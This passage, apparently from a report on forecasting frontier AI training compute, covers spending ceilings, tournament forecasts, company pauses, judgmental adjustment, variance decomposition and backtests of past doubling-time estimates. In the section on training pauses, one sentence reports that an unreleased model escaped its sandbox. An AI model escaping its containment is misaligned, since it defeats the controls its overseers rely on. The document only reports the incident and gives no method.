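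In this version, the weights don't affect forecasts up to 2030, because compute grows at the fast rate until then in all three scenarios.

### The spending limit behind the dates

Epoch AI took its method for setting the dates from a 2018 analysis by Ryan Carey. Carey argued that if compute grows much faster than computing gets cheaper, spending has to rise to make up the difference, and spending can't outgrow the economy for long. Carey concluded that the trend OpenAI had just reported, with compute doubling every few months, could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years. Epoch repeated the analysis with its own, slower growth rate.

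The number of years that fast growth can last is:

years = log(largest possible rise in spending) / (growth in compute − growth in compute per dollar)

Both growth rates are in OOM a year. Working backwards through this formula gives the rise in spending that each published scenario allows. A six-month doubling time is 0.60 OOM a year. In the bearish scenario, cheaper computing provides 0.08 of that, so spending has to provide the other 0.52. Over eight years, that adds up to 4.15 OOM, or a 14,000-fold rise. Leaving out the extra years from specialised chips, the middle scenario also allows a rise of about 14,000-fold, and the bullish one 17,000-fold.

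The three scenarios differ in how fast hardware improves but have almost the same spending limit. If the largest run in 2022 cost $10 million, that limit would be around $150 billion. Someone who thought companies would pay ten times more would have to move all three dates back, by 1.9 years in the bearish scenario and 2.8 in the bullish one. Changing the weights can't represent that view properly, because none of the scenarios includes a higher limit.

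The forecast also depends on the assumed growth rate. At the 3.4-month doubling time that OpenAI estimated in 2018, the same rise in spending would run out in four to five years.

### Cotra's ceiling and the tournament's forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the spending limit explicit in a 2020 report on when developers could afford to train transformative AI. Hadshar summarises the assumptions in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, with spending then doubling every two years until 2040. Spending growth would slow as the cost approached 1% of the largest economy's GDP, and spending would then rise with GDP, at about 3% a year.

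Cotra estimated how much companies would eventually spend on a whole project and what share of that would go to the final training run, then worked backwards to get the two-year doubling time. With US GDP at about $30 trillion in 2025, spending that kept doubling every two years would reach the ceiling of 1% of GDP around 2043. It would reach a ceiling of 0.1% seven years earlier.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the same cost in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The 31 or 32 superforecasters who answered (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) gave a median of $35 million for the largest run by the end of 2024. Their median for 2050 was about $300 million, which implies a doubling time of 8.4 years. For 2040, Cotra's assumptions give $181 billion and the superforecasters' pace gives $130 million, a difference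 of 3.1 orders of magnitude.

The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was much too low. Epoch AI estimated that the largest run of 2023 had already cost more, at $61 million. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in 2024, and Epoch's estimates of the chips and time used imply a cost of $170 million to $790 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. That is 5 to 23 times the superforecasters' median.

Cotra's figure for 2025 was more accurate. Grok 4's training took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost about $700 million at the same price if xAI used H100s in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. Cotra's $1 billion would then be too high by 0.16 OOM, before adjusting for inflation. By the same estimate, the largest run in 2025 probably exceeded the superforecasters' median for 2050.

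Not all of Cotra's spending path was accurate. Its two-year doubling time means growth of 1.4x a year, while Epoch measured growth in training costs of 3.5x a year in November 2026. In 2022, Cotra also became less confident of a $1 billion run by 2025.

These inputs strongly affect forecasts of when transformative AI will be affordable to train. Hadshar reports that Cotra's model puts the chance of this by 2050 at 20% with the superforecasters' medians and 46% with Cotra's own inputs. The doubling time of spending accounted for more of the gap than any other input.

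In its 2023 model, Epoch AI gave an 80% interval of 0.0137% to 1.46% of world output for the most that anyone would spend on a training run. With world output at $117 trillion, that is $16 billion to $1.7 trillion. The range reflects the uncertainty better than a single number would, but it still came from judgement, and Epoch called it tentative.

### A company's projection as an input

Forecasters can use a future value from an AI developer instead of choosing one themselves. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used press reports of OpenAI's projected compute spending up to 2030 to predict AI "time horizons", a measure from the evaluation group METR. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do a software task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

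Whitfill and colleagues assumed that compute drives both training and research into better algorithms. They derived this relationship:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

Time horizons had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If compute growth halved, they would double every 14 months.

OpenAI's projected compute grows at about its past rate until 2028, then more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that growth would stay at the 2029–2030 rate in all later years. Their forecast for an AI with a one-month time horizon moved from 2029 to 2033 at 50% reliability, and became seven years later at 80% reliability. A company's figures for two or three years can therefore determine a forecast well into the next decade. The final year matters most because its growth rate is applied to every year after it.

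The paper describes the scenario as mainly illustrative. Its model excludes the possibility that AI speeds up AI research enough to make compute less of a bottleneck. The model also uses OpenAI's total compute for research and training, so forecasting the company's largest training run from it requires another assumption about that run's share of the total.

OpenAI knows more than outsiders about its contracts and finances. But a company's projections also help it raise money and reserve chips, so they may be higher or lower than its managers privately expect. The company may also change its plans.

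### Predictions, plans and policy goals

This autumn's debate about slowing AI down has produced several dates and numbers that a forecaster could easily put to the wrong use.

| Statement | Type | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's next large pretraining run will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP (Nesov, replying to backslashN) | Prediction | Weigh it against other estimates |
| Anthropic will start that run in January 2027 at the earliest | Company plan | Move one model's date, allowing for further changes |
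| A law should make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors | Policy goal | Estimate the chance of such a law, then its effect |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the policy goal in two 2026 essays. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Pacing means taking enough time to align and safeguard models, with outside evaluators checking the work, rather than halting training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI improving itself, but still called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

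The goal concerns capabilities, which can improve without larger training runs. A forecaster who treats it as a ceiling on FLOP adds their own assumption.

In the November essay, Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) also reports a delay until "at least January".

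Some readers doubted that the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use the time for post-training, as it might have done anyway. Another pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety work, which is a sacrifice for the company. Outsiders can't check when the run would otherwise have begun.

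OpenAI has also paused frontier training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company did so after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported another pause in September, which OpenAI said would last until it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that month, but this delay affects only the date that model enters the data.

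### How much a slowdown would change a forecast

If compute grows 5x a year, the trend rises by 0.08 orders of magnitude in six weeks. A model that comes out six weeks late with its planned compute is therefore 17% below the trend, well within the usual scatter. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay can matter that much to competition between them and still have a tiny effect on a five-year compute forecast.

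A delay that recurs with every generation of models would matter much more. Anthropic says it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Parekh (2026, in *AI*), citing Reuters, contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. The next table assumes that developers normally start a new generation every 26 weeks, that compute grows 5x a year, and that each wait adds its full length to the cycle.

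| Wait per generation | Growth a year | Five-year forecast at 5x is too high by |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4.5x | 1.8x |
| Six weeks | 3.7x | 4.5x |
| 60 days | 3.4x | 7.4x |
| 90 days | 2.9x | 14x |

These are closer to upper limits than to predictions. Developers can do other work during a wait, and they can keep installing chips, which would make the next run larger.

The effect of a possible law also depends on whether it passes. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a law that would cut annual growth from 5x to 3x from the start of 2028. By the start of 2032, the law would lower compute by 0.89 OOM. Weighting that by 30% lowers the average log forecast by 0.27 OOM. A forecaster who treated the law as certain would subtract more than three times as much. The average doesn't show that the two possible outcomes are quite different, so it is better to report both.

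### What research says about judgement

In *Judgmental Forecasting*, Onkal-Atay, Thomson and Pollock review experiments in which people extending series of numbers into the future tended to flatten both rising and falling trends. One likely cause is anchoring, in which people start from a reference point, such as the latest value, and adjust too little. Exponential growth makes the error worse. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria found in 1975 that people who extended exponential series by intuition grossly underestimated them.

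The XPT forecasts of training cost fit this pattern. According to Hadshar, many participants estimated current costs and then applied a modest multiplier. If costs are growing 3.5x a year, a multiplier of three covers less than a year of growth. Anchoring may not be the whole explanation, since some forecasters also used outdated figures to estimate hardware prices.

Onkal-Atay and colleagues also report that people usually make their prediction intervals too narrow and overreact to the newest values in noisy series with sudden jumps. The record for training compute is such a series, so a year without a new record could easily lead a forecaster to choose an early date for growth to end.

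Experiments with artificial series leave out the main reason for using judgement, which is that forecasters may know something that isn't in the data. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) studied real adjustments to statistical forecasts, using more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to improve it most, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests the forecasters were too optimistic.

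The finding that large adjustments help more than small ones probably applies to compute better than the finding that adjustments tend to be too optimistic. People tend to make large adjustments when they know about a specific event, whereas small ones may be little more than tinkering, so changing a fitted growth rate from 4.2x to 4x because it feels high is unlikely to be worthwhile. The finding about optimism came from companies forecasting demand for products, and the XPT superforecasters instead forecast too low.

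### Why forecasters still need it

A regular cinema-goer who has just broken a leg will probably stay at home this week, which could not be predicted from their past visits. Onkal-Atay and colleagues use the psychologist Paul Meehl's term "broken-leg cues" for such information, which is very important but too unusual to include in a statistical model. The few studies that controlled for such knowledge found that it made people's forecasts more accurate.

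A pause in training, a new law or a cancelled data centre could be a broken-leg cue in compute forecasting. A forecaster can act on the news at once, whereas a slowdown can take years to show clearly in the data. The review also notes that judgement has done especially well against statistical models when there were few data points and a long horizon, and both conditions apply to compute forecasting.

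The evidence favours combining a trend forecast and a judged value by a fixed rule instead of by feel, because people tend to give their own forecasts too much weight. With equal weights on the log scale, a trend forecast of 3.1 × 10³⁰ FLOP and a judged value of 10²⁹ FLOP combine to 5.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The forecaster should set the weights before seeing the result.

### Auditing a judgement

A forecaster should record every chosen value with its date, its author, the reason for it and whether it is a prediction, a plan or a goal. Epoch AI did part of this in the change log for its 2023 model. In October 2023 it raised its range for yearly growth in spending from 34–91% to 146–246%, saying that it now preferred the trend for all significant training runs to the trend for only the very largest. If spending starts at $61 million and grows at the middle rate of the range, this change moves the year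 it reaches the middle of Epoch's ceiling from around 2039 to around 2030.

The record should also include the formula that uses the value. In the same model, Epoch AI meant to cap the gains from specialised chips at 250x, but the printed formula takes the larger of the projected gain and 250x, which makes 250x a minimum. The code may well be correct, but someone rebuilding the model from the text would greatly overestimate compute.

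The forecaster should ask for a distribution instead of a single value. Several people can each give the dates by which they think the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. They should answer separately and write down their reasons before seeing one another's numbers, so that they don't all anchor on the first. It also helps to ask about the underlying quantity, because a question about the most a company would pay for a training run is easier to check against evidence than one about when growth will "revert".

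The forecaster then reruns the model without the judgement. In the simplified version of the 2022 projection, removing the judgement about the reversion date raises the average forecast for 2040 by 3.7 orders of magnitude, from 3.7 × 10³¹ to 1.7 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

Once the outcome is known, the two forecasts can be scored by how far each one missed:

value of the judgement = |log actual − log forecast without it| − |log actual − log forecast with it|

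Suppose the trend gave 10²⁸ FLOP, a judged ceiling lowered the forecast to 10²⁷, and the actual figure was 5 × 10²⁷. The trend missed by 0.30 orders of magnitude (OOM) and the judged forecast by 0.70, so the judgement added 0.40 OOM of error. If both forecasts are normal distributions on the log scale with a standard deviation of 0.5 OOM, the trend gave the actual outcome 2.2 times the probability density that the judged forecast did.

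A single score is weak evidence of how good a forecaster's judgement is. If a forecaster gives a sudden slowdown a 10% chance each year, most years should pass without one even if the 10% is right. The forecaster therefore has to collect many such judgements and check whether the events happen about as often as predicted. A ceiling for 2040 can't be scored for years, but the forecaster can also state what it implies for the cost of the largest run in 2028, which can be scored much sooner.

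## How the errors combine as the forecast reaches further ahead

The same model's forecasts for 2027 and 2031 can be uncertain for different reasons. Scatter around a fixed trend is as large at one year as at five, while the error from a wrong growth rate grows each year. Splitting the forecast's variance among its sources shows which source matters most at each horizon, and so where better data or a better argument would help.

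### Splitting the variance

The law of total variance makes the split possible. Suppose the forecaster sorts possible futures into cases, such as one case for each growth curve. The total variance is the average variance within the cases plus the variance between the cases' averages:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | K)] + Var(E[Y | K])

The variance in the base-10 log of a future model's training compute is the average variance around each possible curve plus the variance between the curves' predictions. Suppose two equally likely curves predict 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ FLOP, and models scatter around either one with a variance of 0.09. Each prediction is 0.5 orders of magnitude from their average, so the variance between them is 0.5², or 0.25, and the total variance is 0.34.

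Applying the law again inside each case separates the other sources. With θ for the curve's parameters and J for a judged value:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | K]) + E[Var(E[Y | K, θ] | K)] + E[Var(E[Y | K, θ, J] | K, θ)] + E[Var(Y | K, θ, J)]

From left to right, the terms are the contributions of the curve, its parameters, the judgement and the scatter of individual models. A simulation follows the same order:

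1. Draw a curve, using the weight given to each.
2. Draw that curve's parameters from their estimated distribution.
3. Draw any judged value, such as the date of a slowdown.
4. Calculate the trend at the forecast date.
5. Draw a residual and add it to the trend.
6. Repeat many thousands of times.

Published simulations may leave out some of these draws. Epoch AI's 2023 model of transformative AI drew new growth rates and spending ceilings for each run, with some inputs taken from internal polls. But the published specification uses the same growth equations in every run and adds no random variation for individual models, so the forecast range reflects only uncertainty in parameters and judgement.

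### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 knows the current level of the frontier trend exactly and wants to predict the compute of a single frontier model released one, three or five years later.

| Source | Assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Curve | Growth of 3.3x, 4.35x or 5.3x a year, equally likely | Published slopes, assumed weights |
| Slope | Normal error, standard deviation 0.041 OOM a year | A published 90% interval of 3.6x to 4.9x |
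| Slowdown date | 15% chance in the middle of each of the next five years, 25% chance of later or never | Assumed |
| Growth after the slowdown | 2.5x a year | Recent growth in chip sales |
| Scatter | Normal, standard deviation 0.3 OOM | Assumed |

The three slopes come from Epoch AI's fits of a kinked line, a line with a jump, and a straight line. The interval comes from a kinked line fitted without the AlphaGo systems, and the example uses that interval's width for all three curves. Using each curve's own published interval would raise the average slope variance by only about a tenth.

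The slowdown dates are illustrative, but a slowdown is plausible once training runs stop getting longer or the leading labs can no longer expand their compute faster than the world's chip supply grows. The growth rate after the slowdown, 2.5x a year (0.40 OOM), is Epoch AI's estimate for growth in new chip capacity.

If b is the growth rate before the slowdown, h is the horizon and s is the number of years spent at the slower rate, the forecast is:

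log C = log C₀ + b(h − s) + 0.40s + ε

All the draws are independent, so the variances have exact formulas. At five years, s has a mean of 1.875 and a variance of 2.67. The curve contributes (5 − 1.875)² times the variance of the three slopes, or 9.77 × 0.0071 = 0.070. The slope error contributes 9.77 × 0.0017 = 0.016. The slowdown date contributes the variance of s times the average of (b − 0.40)², or 2.67 × 0.061 = 0.164. Scatter contributes 0.3² = 0.09 at every horizon.

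Variances in the next table are in squared OOM, with shares of the total in brackets. The last row assumes a roughly normal distribution.

| Source | One year | Three years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 0.006 (6%) | 0.038 (20%) | 0.070 (20%) |
| Slope | 0.001 (1%) | 0.009 (5%) | 0.016 (5%) |
| Slowdown date | 0.002 (2%) | 0.053 (28%) | 0.164 (48%) |
| Scatter | 0.090 (90%) | 0.090 (47%) | 0.090 (27%) |
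| Total variance | 0.099 | 0.190 | 0.339 |
| Standard deviation, OOM | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| 90% range, either way | 3.3x | 5.2x | 9.1x |

Scatter is the largest source of error at one and three years, but uncertainty about the slowdown date is larger by the fourth year and is the largest source at five. Error in the slope, the only source that a confidence interval for the growth rate covers, never accounts for more than about 5% of the total.

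The curve's share stops rising after the third year because a slowdown sends all three curves to the same 2.5x, so they stop moving apart. If the forecaster ruled out a slowdown, the curve would account for the largest share of the variance at five years (58%). The standard deviation would barely change, from 0.58 to 0.56 OOM, but average log growth over the five years would rise by 0.43 OOM, a factor of 2.7. Splitting the variance doesn't reveal an error in that average, because the variance only measures how widely the forecasts spread around it.

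### Changing the curve weights

The three curves don't fit the past data equally well, so equal weights are hard to defend, even though they are easy to explain. A standard approximation gives each curve a weight proportional to exp(−BIC/2). On Epoch AI's data including the AlphaGo systems, the curve with a jump gets 96% of the weight, the curve with a kink gets 4%, and the straight line gets almost none. The next table repeats the example with those weights.

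| Source | One year | Three years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Slope | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| Slowdown date | 2% | 33% | 58% |
| Scatter | 96% | 59% | 34% |
| Standard deviation, OOM | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The choice of curve remains unsettled, even though the curve's five-year share falls from 20% to 2%. Without the two AlphaGo systems, the same rule gives the kink 70% and the jump 30%, so which curve is favoured depends on two models from 2017.

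The treatment of scatter matters even more. If each year's 0.3 OOM of scatter persisted, as in a random walk, its variance would reach 0.45 after five years. With equal curve weights, scatter would be the largest source of error at all three horizons and account for 64% of the variance at five years. So a forecaster should publish the shares under several sets of assumptions, and treat a ranking that holds under all of them as more informative than any single percentage.

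### Counting the same slowdown twice

A future slowdown can enter the calculation in two places. A forecaster may include a curve with another break, because a slowdown changes the curve's shape, and may also sample a date for the slowdown, because its timing is a matter of judgment.

Suppose one curve already has growth dropping after two years from 4.35x to 2.5x a year. If a judged slowdown cuts growth again by the same factor at the same time, growth falls to 1.4x a year, and the five-year forecast ends up 5.3 times too low. Counting the slowdown twice can also inflate the variance. In the worked example, listing its variance of 0.164 under both misspecification and judgement would raise the five-year total to 0.503 and widen the 90% range from a factor of 9 to a factor of 15 in either direction.

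The forecaster has to count each event under only one source of error. In the example, the curves describe growth before the slowdown, and only the judged date determines when that growth ends. This choice is partly arbitrary, because calling the slowdown a break in the curve would raise misspecification's five-year share from 20% to 69% without changing the forecast.

### Interactions and Sobol indices

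The sources also interact. A year of slowdown lowers forecast compute by 0.33 OOM if growth would otherwise have been 5.3x, but by only 0.12 OOM if it would have been 3.3x. The effect of the slowdown date therefore depends on the curve, and some of the variance comes from the two sources jointly. The step-by-step split assigns this shared variance to whichever source the forecaster draws later, which in the example is the slowdown date.

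Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, make the shared part visible. Each input Xᵢ has two:

first-order index = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

total index = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

When the inputs are independent, the first-order index is the share of the variance that an input causes alone. The total index adds all its interactions with other inputs. These are the values for the five-year forecast with equal curve weights:

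| Source | First-order | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Curve | 20% | 26% |
| Slope | 5% | 6% |
| Slowdown date | 41% | 48% |
| Scatter | 27% | 27% |
| Sum | 93% | 107% |

The first-order indices add up to 93% because they leave out the interactions. The total indices add up to 107% because they include each interaction twice, once for each of the two sources involved. In this example the interactions are too small to change the ranking.

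For a model without exact formulas, the forecaster can estimate both indices by simulation. To get the slowdown's total index, for example, the forecaster runs each forecast twice, redrawing only the slowdown date the second time. The index is half the average squared difference between the paired results, divided by the total variance.

### When level and slope are correlated

The worked example treats the starting level as known. A forecaster who instead reads it off a fitted line estimates the level and the slope from the same models, so the errors in the two are correlated. Unusually large recent models, for example, raise the end of the line and make it steeper. If the models are evenly spaced in time, the correlation between these errors at the end of the data is about 0.87.

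In the earlier case of 60 models over six years with a scatter of 0.7 OOM, the error in the level contributes a variance of 0.033 five years after the last model, the error in the slope contributes 0.068, and the correlation between them adds 0.082. Adding only the first two figures would leave out 45% of the trend's variance.

Sobol indices are hard to interpret in this situation, as Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, explain. They give exact formulas for a sum of two correlated normal inputs. If the level and slope contribute errors with standard deviations u and v, and the correlation is ρ, the level's part of the variance is (u + ρv)² by the first-order measure and u²(1 − ρ²) by the total measure. With u = 0.18 and v = 0.26, the indices are:

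| Source | First-order | Total | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 91% | 4% | 48% |
| Slope | 96% | 9% | 52% |
| Sum | 186% | 14% | 100% |

The first-order index for the level is high because learning the level would also reveal most of the error in the slope. Its total index is low because the level adds little information once the slope is known.

The Shapley effect, borrowed from a method for dividing a group's gains among its members, averages an input's contribution over every order in which the forecaster could learn the inputs. With two inputs, it is the average of the first-order and total indices. Shapley effects are never negative and always sum to 100%. But Iooss and Prieur show that an input the forecast formula doesn't use can still get a positive share if it is correlated with one the formula does use, so a large effect doesn't prove that changing that input alone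 would change the forecast.

Even the Shapley split depends on where the forecaster measures the line's level. If they measure it at the middle of the data, the level is uncorrelated with the slope, and the shares become 4% for the level and 96% for the slope. Whichever point the forecaster uses, the simulation should draw the level and slope together, for example by taking both from the same bootstrap fit.

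### A precedent from climate science

Climate scientists have split their projections in a similar way. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, used 15 global climate models, each run under three paths for future greenhouse gas emissions. They fitted a smooth curve to each of the 45 temperature projections, then measured three variances:

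- Internal variability is how far temperatures depart from the smooth curves, much like scatter around a compute trend.
- Model uncertainty is how far different climate models disagree under the same emissions path.
- Scenario uncertainty is how far the average projection moves from one emissions path to another, much as a compute forecast moves with the slowdown date.

In climate projections for the next decade, internal variability accounted for 40–60% of the total uncertainty in most regions. Four decades ahead, disagreement between the models was the largest source of uncertainty almost everywhere. By the ninth decade, uncertainty about the emissions path was the largest source over much of the globe.

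Climate scientists also reduce internal variability by forecasting averages over a decade instead of single years. A compute forecaster can similarly forecast the average of ten frontier models. If the models' scatter is independent, averaging cuts its variance from 0.09 to 0.009. In the worked example, uncertainty about the slowdown date is then already the largest source of error at three years, with 48% of the variance. The main source of error at a given horizon can therefore depend on whether the forecast is for a single model or the frontier's average.

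Hawkins and Sutton also divided the uncertainty by the expected warming, because the warming grows with time. By that measure, a compute forecast improves as it reaches further ahead. In the example, the standard deviation falls from 52% of expected log growth at one year to 22% at five.

*Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* (Lehner, Deser and colleagues, 2020) later tested the method with better data from seven climate models, each run at least 16 times under the same emissions path, so that differences between one model's runs directly show its internal variability. The original method worked well for the whole globe, with a potential bias below 20%, but the bias could reach 50% for smaller areas such as the British Isles. A smooth curve fitted to one run can include a slow natural fluctuation as part of the trend. A compute forecaster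 can make the same error and can't check for it by comparing runs, because there is only one history to fit.

Lehner and colleagues note that the three sources of climate uncertainty aren't strictly additive, although a method that allows for interactions gives similar results. They also warn that averaging over emissions paths doesn't give a best estimate, because the paths have no probabilities attached. A compute forecaster who assigns probabilities to slowdown dates gets a usable average, but its quality depends on those probabilities.

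### Averaging across models

Drawing a curve at random in each simulation is a form of model averaging. It weights each curve's forecast by the curve's probability, just as Shimizu's method weights the results for different break dates by their probabilities.

*Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) contrasts this with the usual practice of choosing the best-fitting model and treating it as certain, which sets the variance between models to zero.

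Draper's main example is a forecast of oil prices. In 1980 a working group at Stanford ran ten economic models under twelve scenarios. Under the scenario the group called plausible, the models' average forecast for 1986 was about $39 a barrel, but the actual price was about $13. The spread of the models' forecasts had implied a 90% range of $27 to $51.

Draper redid the forecast with a probability for each scenario and an assumed error for each model's predictions. Disagreement between scenarios contributed 354 to the variance, disagreement between models 363, and prediction error 178. The 90% range widened to between $20 and $92, but the actual price still fell outside it, slightly below the forecast's 1st percentile. Draper argues for averaging because such a forecast, made only with information available in 1980, would have led governments and companies to hedge more.

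The same paper shows why averaging is still needed when models fit past data well. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, no shuttle had flown in temperatures below 53°F, and the forecast for launch was 31°F. Draper compared six statistical models of damage to the seals in the shuttle's boosters. Five fitted the earlier flights almost identically but gave quite different predictions for 31°F. Disagreement between models made up about 30% of the variance at that temperature. Similarly, growth curves that nearly match up to 2026 can diverge by 2031.

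Averaging forecasts usually describes the uncertainty better without reducing it. Draper notes that a combined forecast is less uncertain than its components only if every component is unbiased, and growth curves with different slopes can't all be unbiased.

### Models that nobody considered

Averaging assigns probability only to the models on the list, and the list in the worked example includes a slowdown but no acceleration. If AI sped up the economy enough for compute to grow 8x a year for five years, the total increase would be about 33,000-fold. The example gives less than one chance in a thousand of that much growth, but only because its list contains nothing faster than 5.3x, so the low probability isn't evidence against an acceleration.

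A forecaster could reserve some probability for "something else", but would still have to say how much and which compute values it covers. Draper considers this approach and concludes that the "problem has no solution". Listing every possible model doesn't help either, because the number of possible models grows much faster than the evidence for choosing among them. Hawkins and Sutton describe a similar limit in their results, which measure how much climate models differ from one another, not how much they differ from the future climate.

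The main way to account for events that nobody modelled is to use past forecast errors, which include the effects of such events. The forecaster makes hindcasts from earlier dates, divides each error by the standard deviation the model gave at the time, and takes the root mean square of the results. If this value is 1.5, the forecaster multiplies future standard deviations by 1.5. In the worked example, the five-year range would widen from a factor of 9 in either direction to a factor of 27. Draper suggests a related method, adjusting the weights on the models until their combined forecasts would have been well calibrated in the past.

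The errors used to set a forecast's intervals must come from forecasts of data the model hadn't seen. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies in which intervals based on a model's residuals, its errors on the data used to fit it, were too narrow.

A correction multiplier estimated from past forecast errors is unreliable for compute, because the record has room for only two five-year forecast periods that don't overlap. If two independent, normally distributed errors give a multiplier of 1.5, the 90% confidence interval for the true multiplier runs from 0.9 to 6.6, so the correction could be unnecessary or far too small.

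Pooling errors from other technologies gives a steadier multiplier, but it is only useful if compute behaves like those technologies. Past errors also reflect only the kinds of surprise that have already happened. If every hindcast comes from a period when companies could buy more chips each year, the errors can't show how badly the method would do once companies can no longer increase their purchases.

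## How past forecasts compare with what happened

Forecasters can use past errors to widen the intervals on future forecasts. If they can work out what caused each miss, they also learn what to fix. Most misses combine several errors, so separating them requires a fixed procedure.

### Splitting a miss into parts

The forecaster first saves the original forecast, the data, curve and judged values behind it, and the exact definition of what it predicted. The forecaster then changes one thing at a time and reruns the forecast after each change:

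1. Correct the compute figures that later turned out to be wrong.
2. Replace any judged value, such as the date of a slowdown, with what happened.
3. Re-estimate the growth rate and other parameters with later data, keeping the same curve.
4. Change the curve to one that fits the longer record.
5. Count whatever is left as residual variation.

Let F₀ be the log of the original forecast, F₁ to F₄ the logs after each correction, and y the log of actual compute. Then:

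y − F₀ = (F₁ − F₀) + (F₂ − F₁) + (F₃ − F₂) + (F₄ − F₃) + (y − F₄)

The last part also contains any error in the recorded outcome, because y is usually an outside estimate.

The order in which a forecast's errors are corrected affects how much of the total error is attributed to each. Suppose a five-year forecast has compute growing 0.7 OOM a year for two years, then 0.3 OOM a year after a slowdown the forecaster expected, for a total of 2.3 OOM. Suppose compute actually grows 0.6 OOM a year and slows only after four years, for a total of 2.7 OOM.

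| Order | Due to slowdown date | Due to growth rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the date first | +0.8 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Correct the growth rate first | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Average | +0.7 | −0.3 | +0.4 |

No order is more correct than another, so the fairest way to measure each correction's effect is to average it over all the orders, as in a Shapley effect. Four corrections can be applied in 24 orders, but the average requires only 16 different forecasts. When the forecaster changes the curve before re-estimating its parameters, they fit the new curve to the original data.

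Steps 3 and 4 should leave out the model whose compute the forecaster is trying to explain. A curve fitted to data that includes that model will tend to account for its compute, whatever caused the forecast error.

### The 3.4-month doubling time

OpenAI's 2018 analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, found that compute doubled every 3.4 months and rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes an earlier version of the analysis that gave 3.5 months. Changing the doubling time from 3.5 to 3.4 months raises a five-year forecast by about 40%.

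OpenAI didn't predict a compute figure for any date. It thought growth could continue for several more years if the economic incentive was strong enough, and warned that costs and physics would eventually limit it. The next table therefore tests a simple extension of the trend, from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 to GPT-3 about 31 months later. GPT-3 actually used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. The doubling times are published estimates, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

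| Data behind the growth rate | Doubling time | Predicted growth to GPT-3 | Too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 15 systems, 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months | 560x | 2.57 OOM |
| 31 systems, 2012 to 2017 | 3.7 months | 330x | 2.35 OOM |
| 91 systems, 2012 to 2022 | 5.7 months | 43x | 1.46 OOM |

The second and third rows come from Sevilla and colleagues, whose full dataset of 123 systems was about eight times the size of OpenAI's. Using more systems from nearly the same years reduces the forecast error by 0.22 orders of magnitude, and adding the later years reduces it by another 0.89.

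More than half of the forecast error remains even with the 2022 growth rate. Most of the remaining error probably comes from starting at AlphaGo Zero, which used far more training compute than other systems of its time. A 2018 forecast with the right doubling time would still have been about 29 times too high if it had started from AlphaGo Zero.

The error in the growth rate could be ordinary parameter estimation error. With 31 systems, the 95% interval for the doubling time ran from 2.8 to 6.2 months, which includes the later estimate of 5.7 months. OpenAI gave no interval, but it used half as many systems, so its interval would probably have been wider.

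There is also evidence that a single straight line was the wrong fit. When the two periods are fitted separately, compute doubles every 3.7 months up to December 2017 and every 4.5 months from then until February 2022. Both are faster than the 5.7 months for the whole period because the first line ends near 10²¹ FLOP and the second starts near 5 × 10¹⁹, a twentyfold drop. Without the largest systems the drop is still about fivefold, so the AlphaGo systems can't fully explain it. The mix of systems in the dataset may also have changed.

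Errors in the compute figures explain little of the gap between forecast and outcome. OpenAI aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true values. Suppose there were 15 systems spread evenly over five years, and each estimate had a 90% chance of being within a factor of three. If the errors were independent, the estimated doubling time would typically still be between 3.2 and 3.7 months.

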